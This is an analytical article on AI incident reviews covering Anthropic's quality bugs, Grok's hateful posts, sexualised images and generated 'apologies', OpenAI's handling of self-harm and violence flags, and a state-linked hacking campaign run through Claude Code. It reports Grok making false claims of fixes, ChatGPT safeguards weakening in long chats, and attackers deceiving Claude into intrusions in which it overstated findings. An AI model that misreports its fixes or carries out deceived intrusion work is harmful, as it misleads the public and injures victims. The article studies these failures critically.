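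Anthropic also admitted to relying too heavily on noisy evaluations. Suppose a model usually answers 70 per cent of a 500-question benchmark correctly. Chance moves the score by about 2 percentage points from one run to the next. If a fault degrades 0.8 per cent of the answers, the score falls by at most 0.6 points, too little to notice. At 16 per cent the drop could be large, but it would appear only in a test that goes through the same servers as users' requests. Anthropic later promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch errors like the routing one.

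Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the diagnosis. They limit how and when engineers may read conversations, particularly those that users have not sent in as feedback, so the engineers often lacked the exchanges they needed to reproduce a bug. The rules are worth having despite this drawback. They also made complaints unusually valuable, because a user who reports a bad answer gives engineers an example they can examine. For instance, reports of problems with Opus 3 matched the compiler bug and led Anthropic to reverse the change on that model too.

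Complaints are much weaker evidence of a cause. Three bugs with different symptoms, on different models and platforms, produced reports that contradicted one another. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change to the traffic, which looked routine. Engineers also have some reason to discount complaints that a model has got worse. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison found the episode notable because such complaints so often turn out to be unfounded.

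Many users suspected that Anthropic had weakened Claude on purpose to save computing power. Anthropic flatly denied this and attributed the reported problems to "infrastructure bugs alone". Its evidence does not support so strong a claim. Anthropic could not read most of the conversations behind the complaints, and it never managed to reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4. It could safely have claimed that the bugs explained many of the complaints and that it had found no sign of another cause.

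### Whether Anthropic applied the lessons in 2026

Complaints returned in March 2026, this time about Claude Code. On 23 April Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which blamed three changes to the product around the model:

- On 4 March it lowered the default reasoning effort, meaning how long Claude thinks before answering, from high to medium. Long thinking had made the screen seem frozen. It reversed the change on 7 April.
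- On 26 March it tried to save users money by clearing Claude's old reasoning once when they came back to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude forgot why it was doing things and repeated itself. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that restricted the length of Claude's messages. It removed the line on 20 April, after one evaluation had shown a 3 per cent drop for two models.

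InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains why the symptoms varied so much. Each change reached a different group of users on its own schedule, much as the bugs of 2025 had.

Again, neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its staff's use of the product initially reproduced the problems. The memory bug had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of tests. Staff were also running versions of Claude Code that differed from the public one, and two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to see. The line in the system prompt had gone through several weeks of testing. Engineers found the damage only when they removed lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations than they had used before the launch.

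Anthropic's 2025 promises dealt mainly with its servers, and in 2026 it could immediately confirm that the servers were sound. Better monitoring may be the reason, though Anthropic didn't claim so. It would therefore be unfair to say that Anthropic had ignored its own postmortem. But the lesson that a company must test what its users actually run applies to apps as well as servers, and Anthropic had not applied it to its app. It has since promised to have more staff use the exact public version, run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and roll out risky changes gradually. Like OpenAI's review, neither post includes owners or deadlines for the promised changes.

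Anthropic also repeated that it never intentionally degrades its models. That is true of the weights, but on 4 March it made medium effort the default for the sake of speed, even though its own tests had shown that this gave slightly less intelligent answers. A programmer who gets worse code by default will not care much whether the weights changed.

LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) accuses the company of silently degrading the product for seven weeks. The charge is fair for two of the three changes but too harsh for the change in effort, which Anthropic had announced in a message inside Claude Code. The article's main point is also fair, that developers need to be told about an incident while it is happening and not only given a detailed explanation weeks later. Fortune (2026) quoted users who felt "gaslit", and one who appreciated the postmortem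 but did not trust it.

### What "unauthorized" and "deprecated" leave unexplained

xAI's chatbot, Grok, answers people publicly on X, the social network that xAI also runs. On 14 May 2025 it began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about a baseball player's salary or the changing name of the television company HBO. xAI explained the next evening that somebody had made "an unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning. Gizmodo printed the explanation and found that it raised more questions than it answered.

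The change to the prompt explains why Grok produced those replies, but not why nobody prevented the change. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI wrote only that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented", which restates the problem. A useful review would explain whether one person could change the live prompt without a colleague's approval, what access that person had and why, and whether the company was alerted by an alarm or only by X users' mockery. It need not name the employee, and xAI did not.

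The missing explanation is more serious because xAI had already had a similar failure. In February 2025, Grok briefly censored sources about misinformation spread by Musk and President Trump, and xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had made an unapproved change, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Two unapproved changes in about three months suggest weak controls rather than bad luck.

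After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. Less than two months later, on 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

Musk first blamed users, writing that Grok had been "too compliant" to their prompts. Late on 11 July xAI apologised and gave a fuller account, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code upstream of the chatbot had brought deprecated instructions (ones marked for retirement) back into use. xAI ran experiments to find the lines responsible and named three instructions: not to fear offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post being answered, and to reply like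 a human and keep things engaging. A chatbot with those instructions would tend to join in when a thread was full of hatred.

This explanation was better than the one in May. xAI described its method, quoted the instructions and explained how they produced the effect, but it still left out a good deal.

xAI stressed that the update was "independent of the underlying language model", according to a statement reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The experiments cannot rule out that the model contributed. By removing one instruction at a time while keeping the same model, engineers can learn which lines set off that model, but not whether another model would have praised Hitler when told to be engaging. In Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University,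 said the posts did not surprise him because developers initially train such models on unfiltered text from the internet.

xAI had also given Grok a rather similar instruction openly, a few days earlier. Over the 4 July weekend it told the chatbot to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported. xAI removed that instruction on 8 July, yet it is not among the three that the company blamed. The experiments may have cleared it. If so, xAI should have mentioned it, because a leftover that nobody wanted is a more comfortable cause than a decision somebody made that week.

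xAI also did not explain why the remedies it had promised in May did not help. A rule against unreviewed edits to the system prompt can miss instructions that arrive through other code, and the public learns little from a published prompt if the software adds more text before it reaches the model. Reviewers would need to check everything the model receives. On monitoring, xAI's staff saw the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, but the update remained live for 16 hours, until about 3 pm. xAI gave no reason for the delay of at least three hours between seeing the replies and shutting the update down. By March 2026, X was investigating Grok for racist posts again, according to the OECD's machine-written summary *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026).

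### The apology that nobody at xAI wrote

In the last days of 2025, X users discovered that Grok would turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images and post them publicly. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in an earlier nine-day period, according to The New York Times (2026). Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

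Around New Year, a post on Grok's account expressed deep regret for one such image of two young girls, described "a failure in safeguards" and announced that xAI was reviewing the matter. Newsweek and many other outlets reported that Grok had apologised. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) points out that most of them left out that a user had just asked the chatbot to write a heartfelt apology. When another user asked for "a defiant non-apology", Grok produced one that called the images "just pixels" and told people who minded to log off.

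A second Grok text spread even further. Futurism reported that Grok had replied to a user who had been flagging the problem for days, "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them." Reuters used the reply in a headline, "Grok says safeguard lapses led to images of 'minors in minimal clothing' on X". The article, which Deccan Herald carried, also quoted xAI's own emailed reply to Reuters, "Legacy Media Lies".

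So a reader could easily believe that the company had found the fault and was repairing it, although it had told Reuters neither. A month later, Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026) still attributed the chatbot's phrases to xAI. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) avoids this mistake by stating that xAI did not respond and, separately, that the chatbot "generated a post".

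Journalists had some excuse for confusing Grok's replies with xAI's statements. In July 2025 xAI used Grok's account to publish both its first statement about the antisemitic posts and its real apology. The same account then posted chatbot replies that called MechaHitler "a bug-induced nightmare". When a company mixes its own announcements with generated text, it is hard to tell them apart. A separate account for statements written by people would solve this at almost no cost.

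xAI was not completely silent in January. A member of its technical staff acknowledged the problem publicly and wrote that the team was working on "tightening" the safeguards, according to KnowTechie. The Present Age's *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* therefore goes slightly too far in claiming that no one at xAI had said anything. But an employee's brief post is a long way from a company's account of what went wrong.

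### Why a chatbot cannot confess

A language model produces text that plausibly continues its input. If someone requests a heartfelt apology, the text is likely to include regret, an account of a failure and a promise of review, because apologies usually do. Some of the details can be correct, since the software may supply the model with recent posts or news. But the model can produce the apology without anyone checking xAI's logs or plans or asking its engineers, and it has no memory of the decisions that shaped it.

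Grok's record shows how unreliable such statements are about causes. In May 2025 CNBC asked Grok whether xAI had programmed it to promote "white genocide". Grok answered no, but xAI then disclosed that somebody had inserted an instruction to give a specific response on a political topic. In January 2026 Grok announced an urgent repair, but several days later reporters at WIRED still counted at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or various states of undress in under five minutes. AI Investigations' advice to treat a model's statements as artifacts also applies here.

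An investigator can still use such a statement as a lead. If a chatbot recites what look like hidden instructions, someone at the company can compare the text with the real file and use the file as evidence.

An admission also has to come from someone with the authority to make it. When a company admits a failure, a person who can find out the facts commits the company to an account of events, and others can hold it to that account later. Nobody at xAI had approved the apology or was bound to act on it. xAI is still responsible for what its chatbot publishes, including both the images and the false reassurance. Reporting the reassurance as an apology makes it easier for the company to avoid responsibility for either.

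### Who could find out whether they were affected

Developers could compare the dates, models and platforms in Anthropic's postmortem with their own records and see whether they had used Sonnet 4 during the affected week, but they could not tell whether their own requests had been misrouted. Anthropic had worked out what share of Claude Code users the routing error affected, so it presumably had records that could identify many of them, but it mentioned no individual notices. A notice would have helped anyone who had put Claude's faulty code into a product.

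Anthropic's earlier notices were less accurate. In *Model output quality* (2025), a series of updates on its status page, Anthropic told users on 9 September that the routing error had degraded "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. This may be true of the whole period, but the update omitted the 16 per cent peak and the 30 per cent of Claude Code users affected. In the same update, Anthropic said it had rolled out the fix and resolved the incident, a week before the fix had reached all of its own platform. The same day, the blog post *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025) demanded routing percentages and exact rollout times. Anthropic supplied percentages and dates eight days later.

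In 2026 Anthropic gave version numbers for two of the fixes and reset the usage limits of every subscriber. The reset was a sensible way to compensate people without establishing who had suffered. It suited the memory bug well, which Anthropic believes had used up people's allowances too fast, but it did not help anyone whose code had gone wrong.

xAI gave a start time for both of its 2025 incidents and a duration for the July one. Grok's replies on X were public, so people who had received one could look at it, at least until xAI began deleting the worst. For the images this was no help, because the people harmed were mostly not the ones using Grok. Some women found altered pictures of themselves in the replies to their own photographs. Others, and many of the children, may never have known.

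X held the posts and could often have written to the account that published the original photograph. Press coverage of its statements mentions no such message. Early in January, its safety account warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Those users were a threat cause, but Grok had carried out their requests and published the results, and victims could not learn anything about their own pictures from a warning to the culprits.

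On 8 January, X limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users. On 14 January, according to DW, X's safety team announced measures, covering all users, to stop the account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Nine Reuters reporters then tested Grok with dozens of prompts and found that it still produced sexualised images, even when they told it the person had not consented. X and xAI did not address Reuters' detailed questions.

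Regulators can require companies to answer questions. Ofcom, which enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, used its formal powers to examine how X had assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report it and how X handled their reports. In October 2026, nine months after opening the investigation, Ofcom had still not decided whether X had broken the law.

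## Warnings missed or not passed on in ChatGPT

Users discovered many of the faults in Claude and Grok before the companies did. In two cases involving ChatGPT, OpenAI's automated systems raised flags long before the public knew, and people are now arguing in court about what should have happened next. The cases are the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine and the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which a ChatGPT user killed eight people.

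Most of the evidence comes from the two sides in these lawsuits, and each picks the facts that help it. No court or regulator appears to have decided yet whether OpenAI was at fault in either case.

### What OpenAI admitted in August 2025

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and soon told it about suicidal thoughts. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a California state court on 26 August 2025. The *Raine v. OpenAI complaint* alleges that the company designed a defective product and failed to warn people about it. The same day, OpenAI published a blog post, *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). The company did not name the family but wrote that "recent heartbreaking cases" had led it to publish sooner than planned.

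In the post, OpenAI admitted two weaknesses. One was in the model itself. ChatGPT's safeguards work better in short exchanges, and parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks its rules many messages later. OpenAI did not explain why. A likely reason is that the model processes the whole conversation before each answer, so a long history can outweigh the behavior it learned in training.

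Long conversations would be riskier even if the safeguards did not weaken, because each additional answer could be unsafe. To find out whether the safeguards do weaken, reviewers have to compare the failure rate per answer early and late in a conversation. OpenAI did not publish these rates in the post.

The other weakness was in OpenAI's classifiers, which are supposed to block answers that go against the model's safety training. Some answers got through, usually because a classifier had underestimated how severe the content was. For example, if a system blocks everything scoring above 0.80, a dangerous answer that scores 0.65 will get through. Engineers can retrain the classifier to score such answers higher, or lower the threshold to 0.60. The lower threshold would stop this answer but also more harmless ones, perhaps including help with an essay on *Hamlet*. OpenAI wrote that it was tuning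 its thresholds.

These admissions, made on the day of a lawsuit, were real but fell well short of a post-incident review. OpenAI did not describe or date any particular failure. It wrote that it had "learned over time" about the problem with long conversations but did not say when, which matters to the parents' claim that OpenAI failed to warn people. It also did not say how long a conversation had to be before the safeguards became unreliable, so other parents could not tell whether to worry about an hour of chatting or a month of it.

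### The flags on Adam Raine's account

The parents' lawyers also rely on OpenAI's moderation data, as Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen’s Suicide* reports. They allege that the company's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with a confidence above 50 per cent and 23 above 90 per cent.

If the figures are accurate, the system's underestimating severity cannot fully explain the failure, because it gave 23 messages near-certain scores for self-harm. Those scores do not directly measure danger, since a novelist can write unmistakably about self-harm without being at risk. But 377 flags on one account in less than a year form a pattern that a system can miss if it judges messages one at a time.

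The parents allege that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations or sent them to human reviewers, but did neither. They also say the company already used this technology to block requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

OpenAI said that when its systems detected users planning to harm others, a small team reviewed the conversations. The team could ban accounts, and if it found an imminent threat, OpenAI might inform the police. OpenAI described no similar review for users at risk of harming themselves, and said it did not refer those cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

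If nobody had the job of reading flags about self-harm, the fault would lie in a specification that didn't send them to anyone, not in a slow or careless reviewer. The classifier may have worked, and more accurate scores would not fix the problem. Privacy is a good reason not to send officers to the home of a teenager who has confided in a chatbot, but it is a much weaker reason to let hundreds of flags pass without a person looking at the account.

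OpenAI has since added options between calling the police and leaving the matter to the chatbot. Its *Update on mental health-related work* describes safety notifications for parents who use parental controls, and a feature that lets users name someone for ChatGPT to notify. Both help only families who have set them up beforehand.

### OpenAI's defence and the state of the case

OpenAI answered the lawsuit in November 2025. It denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and attributed the harm at least partly to his "misuse" of the product, Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. It pointed out that its terms forbid users to seek advice about self-harm, and argued that Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT and that the complaint quoted his chats selectively. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the response "disturbing" and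 said Adam had used ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act.

A reviewer who accepted the word "misuse" would have to record the cause as a threat, which would put a distressed teenager in the same category as organised attackers trying to exploit a model. The safeguards exist because people in crisis will type things that the terms of use forbid, so a breach of those terms does not explain why the safeguards failed.

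The argument about Adam's earlier difficulties is stronger, but mainly in court, where the question is whether OpenAI is legally responsible for his death. A reviewer looks for contributing factors, and a failed safeguard can contribute to a death that also had other causes. A company defending itself in court has a reason not to publish such a review, since every factor it lists could help the other side.

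The chat logs in OpenAI's filing are under seal, so outsiders cannot check which side has quoted them more fairly. The litigation has grown. According to OpenAI, a court has coordinated a number of mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single California proceeding. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October 2026. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) report in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* that two days earlier, eight state attorneys general had each sued OpenAI over risks to children and other vulnerable users.

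OpenAI has published more about its repairs than about the failure. In October 2025 it announced that an update had reduced unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 per cent. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the share of suicide-related responses that met OpenAI's standard rose from 77 to 91 per cent. The company also claimed reliability above 95 per cent in long, difficult conversations, the problem it had admitted that August. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and the figures don't show whether its classifiers now judge severity better. Such scores can also drop again, as they did in simulated conversations about self-harm with the new default model of August 2026.

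OpenAI later began giving ChatGPT short safety summaries of relevant earlier context to help it recognize warnings that build up over time. OpenAI's *ChatGPT recognize context in sensitive conversations* reports that safe responses improved by 39 per cent in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52 per cent in cases of harm to others. The summaries scored a good 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, but some presumably contain mistakes about the person they describe.

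### A flag, a ban and no call to the police

In the Tumbler Ridge case, a person did look. OpenAI set out its version in a letter that O’Leary (2026), its vice president of global policy, sent to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. Together with press reports, it gives this sequence:

- June 2025: An automated system flags the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who has been describing gun violence over several days. After human review, OpenAI bans the account but does not alert the police.
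- 10 February 2026: Van Rootselaar, now 18, kills eight people, six of them at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, and then herself. Another 27 people are injured.
- After the attack: OpenAI contacts the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). Once her name is public, it discovers that she had a second account and shares that too.
- The following week: The public learns about the flag and the ban from the press.
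- 24 February: OpenAI meets Canadian ministers. O'Leary sends her letter two days later.
- 24 April: A local news site publishes an apology from Altman.

The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) made the story public. It reported that the posts had alarmed employees and that about a dozen of them had debated whether to act. OpenAI confirmed that it had considered a referral. The classifier and the procedure for passing its flag to people had therefore both worked in June, and the dispute is about the decision those people reached.

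According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect* (2026), OpenAI's rule was to inform the police only of "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary wrote that staff had not identified credible and imminent planning from what they could see at the time.

The plaintiffs, however, claim that two employees who reviewed the account believed there was a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, according to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026). Lawsuits filed in September 2026 allege that officials responsible for public relations overrode the safety team, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (OPB, 2026).

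Anyone investigating the case afterward would need to know which account is true, because the two need different fixes. If OpenAI's account is true, staff applied the rule correctly, but the rule was too narrow. It required danger to be imminent, and the attack came almost eight months after the ban, so the messages might not have met that test in June even if staff had understood them perfectly. If the plaintiffs' account is true, staff reviewers believed the danger was serious enough and managers stopped them. That would be a response failure, and rewriting the rule would do little to prevent another one, so OpenAI would have to change who can overrule a staff reviewer and for what reasons.

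It is also uncertain whether a call would have saved anyone. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers argue that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, and that Van Rootselaar's use of ChatGPT fell from about 30 messages a day to about three from November 2025. But Mother Jones reported that the banned account had discussed an attack on a famous real mall, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*. Cheng and Jones report that Van Rootselaar had also made a Roblox game that involved shooting people in a mall, which Roblox removed the day after the massacre. Neither company could see the other's records. The police might have been able to combine such evidence, though nobody knows what they would have done with it.

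Detection worked in June 2025 but failed in the months that followed. Although OpenAI has a system for finding people who return after a ban for violence, it did not find Van Rootselaar's second account until her name was in the news.

### Why most flags are false

OpenAI could not have sent every flag to the police, because most flags are false when a danger is rare, even if the classifier is very accurate.

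Suppose 10 messages in a million are dangerous. A classifier catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. It raises about 10 true alerts (0.99 × 10) and about 1,000 false ones (0.001 × 999,990), so only about 1 alert in 100 is real. Because the base rate, the share of all messages that are dangerous, is so low, even a tiny error rate on harmless messages produces far more false alerts than there are dangerous messages.

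People then have to sort the alerts. At five minutes each, the 1,010 alerts from one million messages take one reviewer about 84 hours, or more than ten working days. The referral rule affects which cases reach the police. In the table, reviewers under a broad rule report 90 per cent of the dangerous cases they see and 5 per cent of the harmless ones. Under a strict rule, which requires a stated target and time, they report 30 per cent of the dangerous cases and 0.2 per cent of the harmless ones.

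| Stage | Dangerous | Harmless | Dangerous share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All messages | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the classifier | about 10 | about 1,000 | 1% |
| Reported under the broad rule | about 9 | about 50 | 15% |
| Reported under the strict rule | about 3 | about 2 | 60% |

Under the strict rule, the police visit almost none of the harmless people, but they never hear about seven of the ten dangerous ones. Under the broad rule, they hear about nine of the ten but also visit 50 people who would not have hurt anyone. Neither rule is obviously right, and a better classifier would not remove the need to choose between a strict rule and a broad one.

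According to heise online's *ChatGPT*, OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.01 per cent of messages, or 100 in every million, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is a different danger from violence, but the rate is ten times the one in the example.

Base rates are a weaker excuse in the Tumbler Ridge case than in the case of raw alerts. By the time OpenAI decided against a referral, the account was no longer one of a thousand such alerts, because staff had read the messages, debated them and banned the user. Each of these steps removes harmless people, so the proportion of dangerous people among those who remain should be much higher than 1 per cent. It may still be low, since most people OpenAI bans for violent talk will presumably never attack anyone. O'Leary's letter gives no figure for the number of such bans.

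### What reviewers of a missed warning need to examine

Reviewers can test a threshold by running past messages through the classifier at several settings and counting the true and false alerts at each. Counting the dangerous messages it misses is harder. In the example, the classifier misses only one dangerous message in every ten million messages, so a random sample of 10,000 unflagged messages would almost certainly contain none. Companies will mostly learn about misses from users, the police or the news, so each one is valuable evidence. O'Leary promised that OpenAI would periodically reassess the thresholds it uses to detect violence, but not that it would publish the results.

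A review should examine workload just as closely, because a team that finds one real danger in every hundred alerts will come to expect false alarms, particularly late in a long shift. It should establish how many alerts each person handled, how much time they had for each one, and whether they could see the whole account or only the message that triggered the alert. OpenAI has called its team small and has disclosed little else about it.

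OpenAI has changed its referral rule. According to O'Leary, the criteria are now more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the "target, means, and timing" of an attack. Experts in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. OpenAI says it would now refer the account it banned in June 2025, which concedes that the old rule gave the wrong answer in that case.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun to refine the criteria with experts "several months ago", which seems to place the work before the attack. If the new criteria were already in force, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had banned under the old ones. O'Leary does not mention any such check in the letter. It would have been sensible, because there are far fewer accounts banned for violence than raw alerts. It would also have shown how many other people OpenAI would report to the police under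 the new criteria, which is the drawback of the change.

The review should also cover people whom OpenAI wrongly reports to the police. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a post by the plaintiffs' law firm, Edelson, says OpenAI told the Globe and Mail that frequent referrals could cause "distress" to a young person if officers arrived unannounced. The argument is sound, even though it suits OpenAI. Armed officers at the door can be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis, and people who fear being reported may stop telling anyone what they are thinking. The company should count wrongful reports, ask the police how they ended, and give people a way to contest a ban. Otherwise it will see only the harm caused by not reporting, because a frightening police visit to a harmless teenager doesn't make the news the way a massacre does.

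### What Tumbler Ridge learned from OpenAI

OpenAI contacted the police soon after the attack but did not tell the town what it knew. The company met provincial officials the next day and did not tell them about the flagged chats, according to a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, which is weak evidence for such a serious claim. Residents learned about the June ban from the press.

In March, Altman promised the mayor and British Columbia's premier, David Eby, to apologise to the community. Tumbler RidgeLines published his letter in full a month later in *OpenAI apologizes to Tumbler Ridge* (2026). Altman wrote that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", and explained that the three men had agreed the town needed time to grieve. Unlike the apology Grok generated, this one came from someone who could commit the company to it, and it named the decision he regretted.

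It explained very little. Altman did not mention the debate among his staff. He also left out the second account and the new referral rule, both of which O'Leary had told a minister about two months earlier. Bereaved families received condolences and a general promise to work with governments. Altman could have included these facts in a few plain sentences and named someone at OpenAI whom families could ask for more information.

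Relations then got worse. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that Eby accused OpenAI in September of walking away from mediation. The province's attorney general complained that the company had refused to share the chat history. Both speak for a government that is suing OpenAI, but the province's independent privacy commissioner has a similar complaint. The commissioner's office asked OpenAI in February for information about its policies and its exchanges with Van Rootselaar, opened an investigation in June when the company did not comply, and in September ordered it to produce documents. OpenAI is challenging the order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

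In November, OpenAI asked a federal judge in California to dismiss all 41 lawsuits over the shooting, arguing that the constitutional right to free speech protects conversations with chatbots and that it had no duty to warn the police. One plaintiff, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. These arguments do not contradict Altman's apology, because a company can regret staying silent even if the law allowed it. But families who read both the apology and the arguments will find it hard to tell what OpenAI thinks it owed them.

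OpenAI also tried to keep the chat records sealed, partly by arguing that disclosure could harm the police investigation. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected this argument on 3 December 2026. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that no Canadian authority had formally asked for secrecy and that the RCMP had taken no position. She ordered most of the material made public by 8 December, with the passages that explain how to make weapons removed. She has not yet ruled on whether OpenAI had a duty to act on the chats.

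## The spying campaign run through Claude Code (2025)

In mid-September 2025, while the campaign was still going on, Anthropic's staff noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code. They concluded that a group working for the Chinese state, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, was using it to break into other organisations' computers. The incident would not have happened without this group, so it plainly has a threat cause, but it is much less clear whether that is the only cause.

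### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a 13-page report of 13 November, gives the main facts:

- Investigation: ten days from detection, during which Anthropic banned accounts as it found them.
- Targets: about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.
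- Successful intrusions: "a handful".
- Claude's share: 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.
- Notices: to authorities, industry partners and, "as appropriate", affected organisations.

The attackers misled Claude about the purpose of the work. They chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude looked for weaknesses, broke in and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy. In a shorter post with the same title, Anthropic estimated that humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign.

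Anthropic said it had notified organisations "as appropriate", but not how many, or whether they included those that the attackers had tried and failed to enter. Notices were urgent because banning the group from Claude would not remove it from anyone's network, and an organisation that was not told might still have had an intruder weeks later. In one example in the report, Claude created a backdoor account on a victim's system, and Anthropic saw signs that the group had handed lasting access to other teams.

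The attackers also took login details, so the owners of those accounts were affected too. Anthropic probably had to leave notifying them to the organisations that held the accounts. Its report does not mention whether anyone did.

### How sure Anthropic was about the culprit

Unlike engineers reviewing a server bug, people reviewing a case of misuse need to judge who the attackers were. This judgement, called attribution, helps them work out what the attackers wanted, who else is in danger and whether the group is likely to come back. Readers also need to know how confident the reviewers are, and why.

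Anthropic had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored GTG-1002, but its report did not explain why. SC Media pointed this out, and added that no government intelligence agency had publicly backed the claim. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave several reasons in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets would interest China's Ministry of State Security. The group also mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was more evidence that he could not share.

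A month later Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities, testified before Congress. He added in his prepared statement that the operators kept to Chinese lunch breaks (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

Office hours are weak evidence, since several countries share China's time zone and an impostor could keep the same hours. The overlap in infrastructure is stronger evidence, but outsiders could not examine it. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop it was odd for Chinese state hackers to use an American model when they had private ones and were likely to be caught on Claude. She suggested they had wanted to be seen. This speculation casts doubt on the group's motive more than on its identity.

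By September 2026 Anthropic was calling the campaign "suspected state-sponsored". This may just be house style, because it used the same adjective for other state groups. But the phrase sounds less certain than "high confidence", and anyone relying on the attribution would want to know whether Anthropic had changed its mind.

### What the attackers gained from Claude

Reviewers of misuse also have to estimate how much the model added to what the attackers could have done without it, which developers call uplift. GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on free, publicly available hacking tools, and Graham testified that the campaign produced no fundamentally new techniques. The gain was therefore mainly in labour and speed. Graham's preliminary estimate was that one human operator with Claude had done the work of a ten-person team.

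The figure of 80 to 90 per cent is harder to interpret, because Anthropic did not explain how it calculated the figure. In one example in the report, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes. Measured by time, the human share of that operation was about 3 or 4 per cent. But Klein told CyberScoop that humans had built the framework, the software that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part of the whole system. If that work counts, Claude's share of the total falls, possibly by a lot.

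Claude also made the attackers' work harder by inventing results. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check everything. Anthropic wrote in the full report that Claude "frequently overstated findings", but in the shorter post for a wider audience it wrote only that Claude "occasionally hallucinated".

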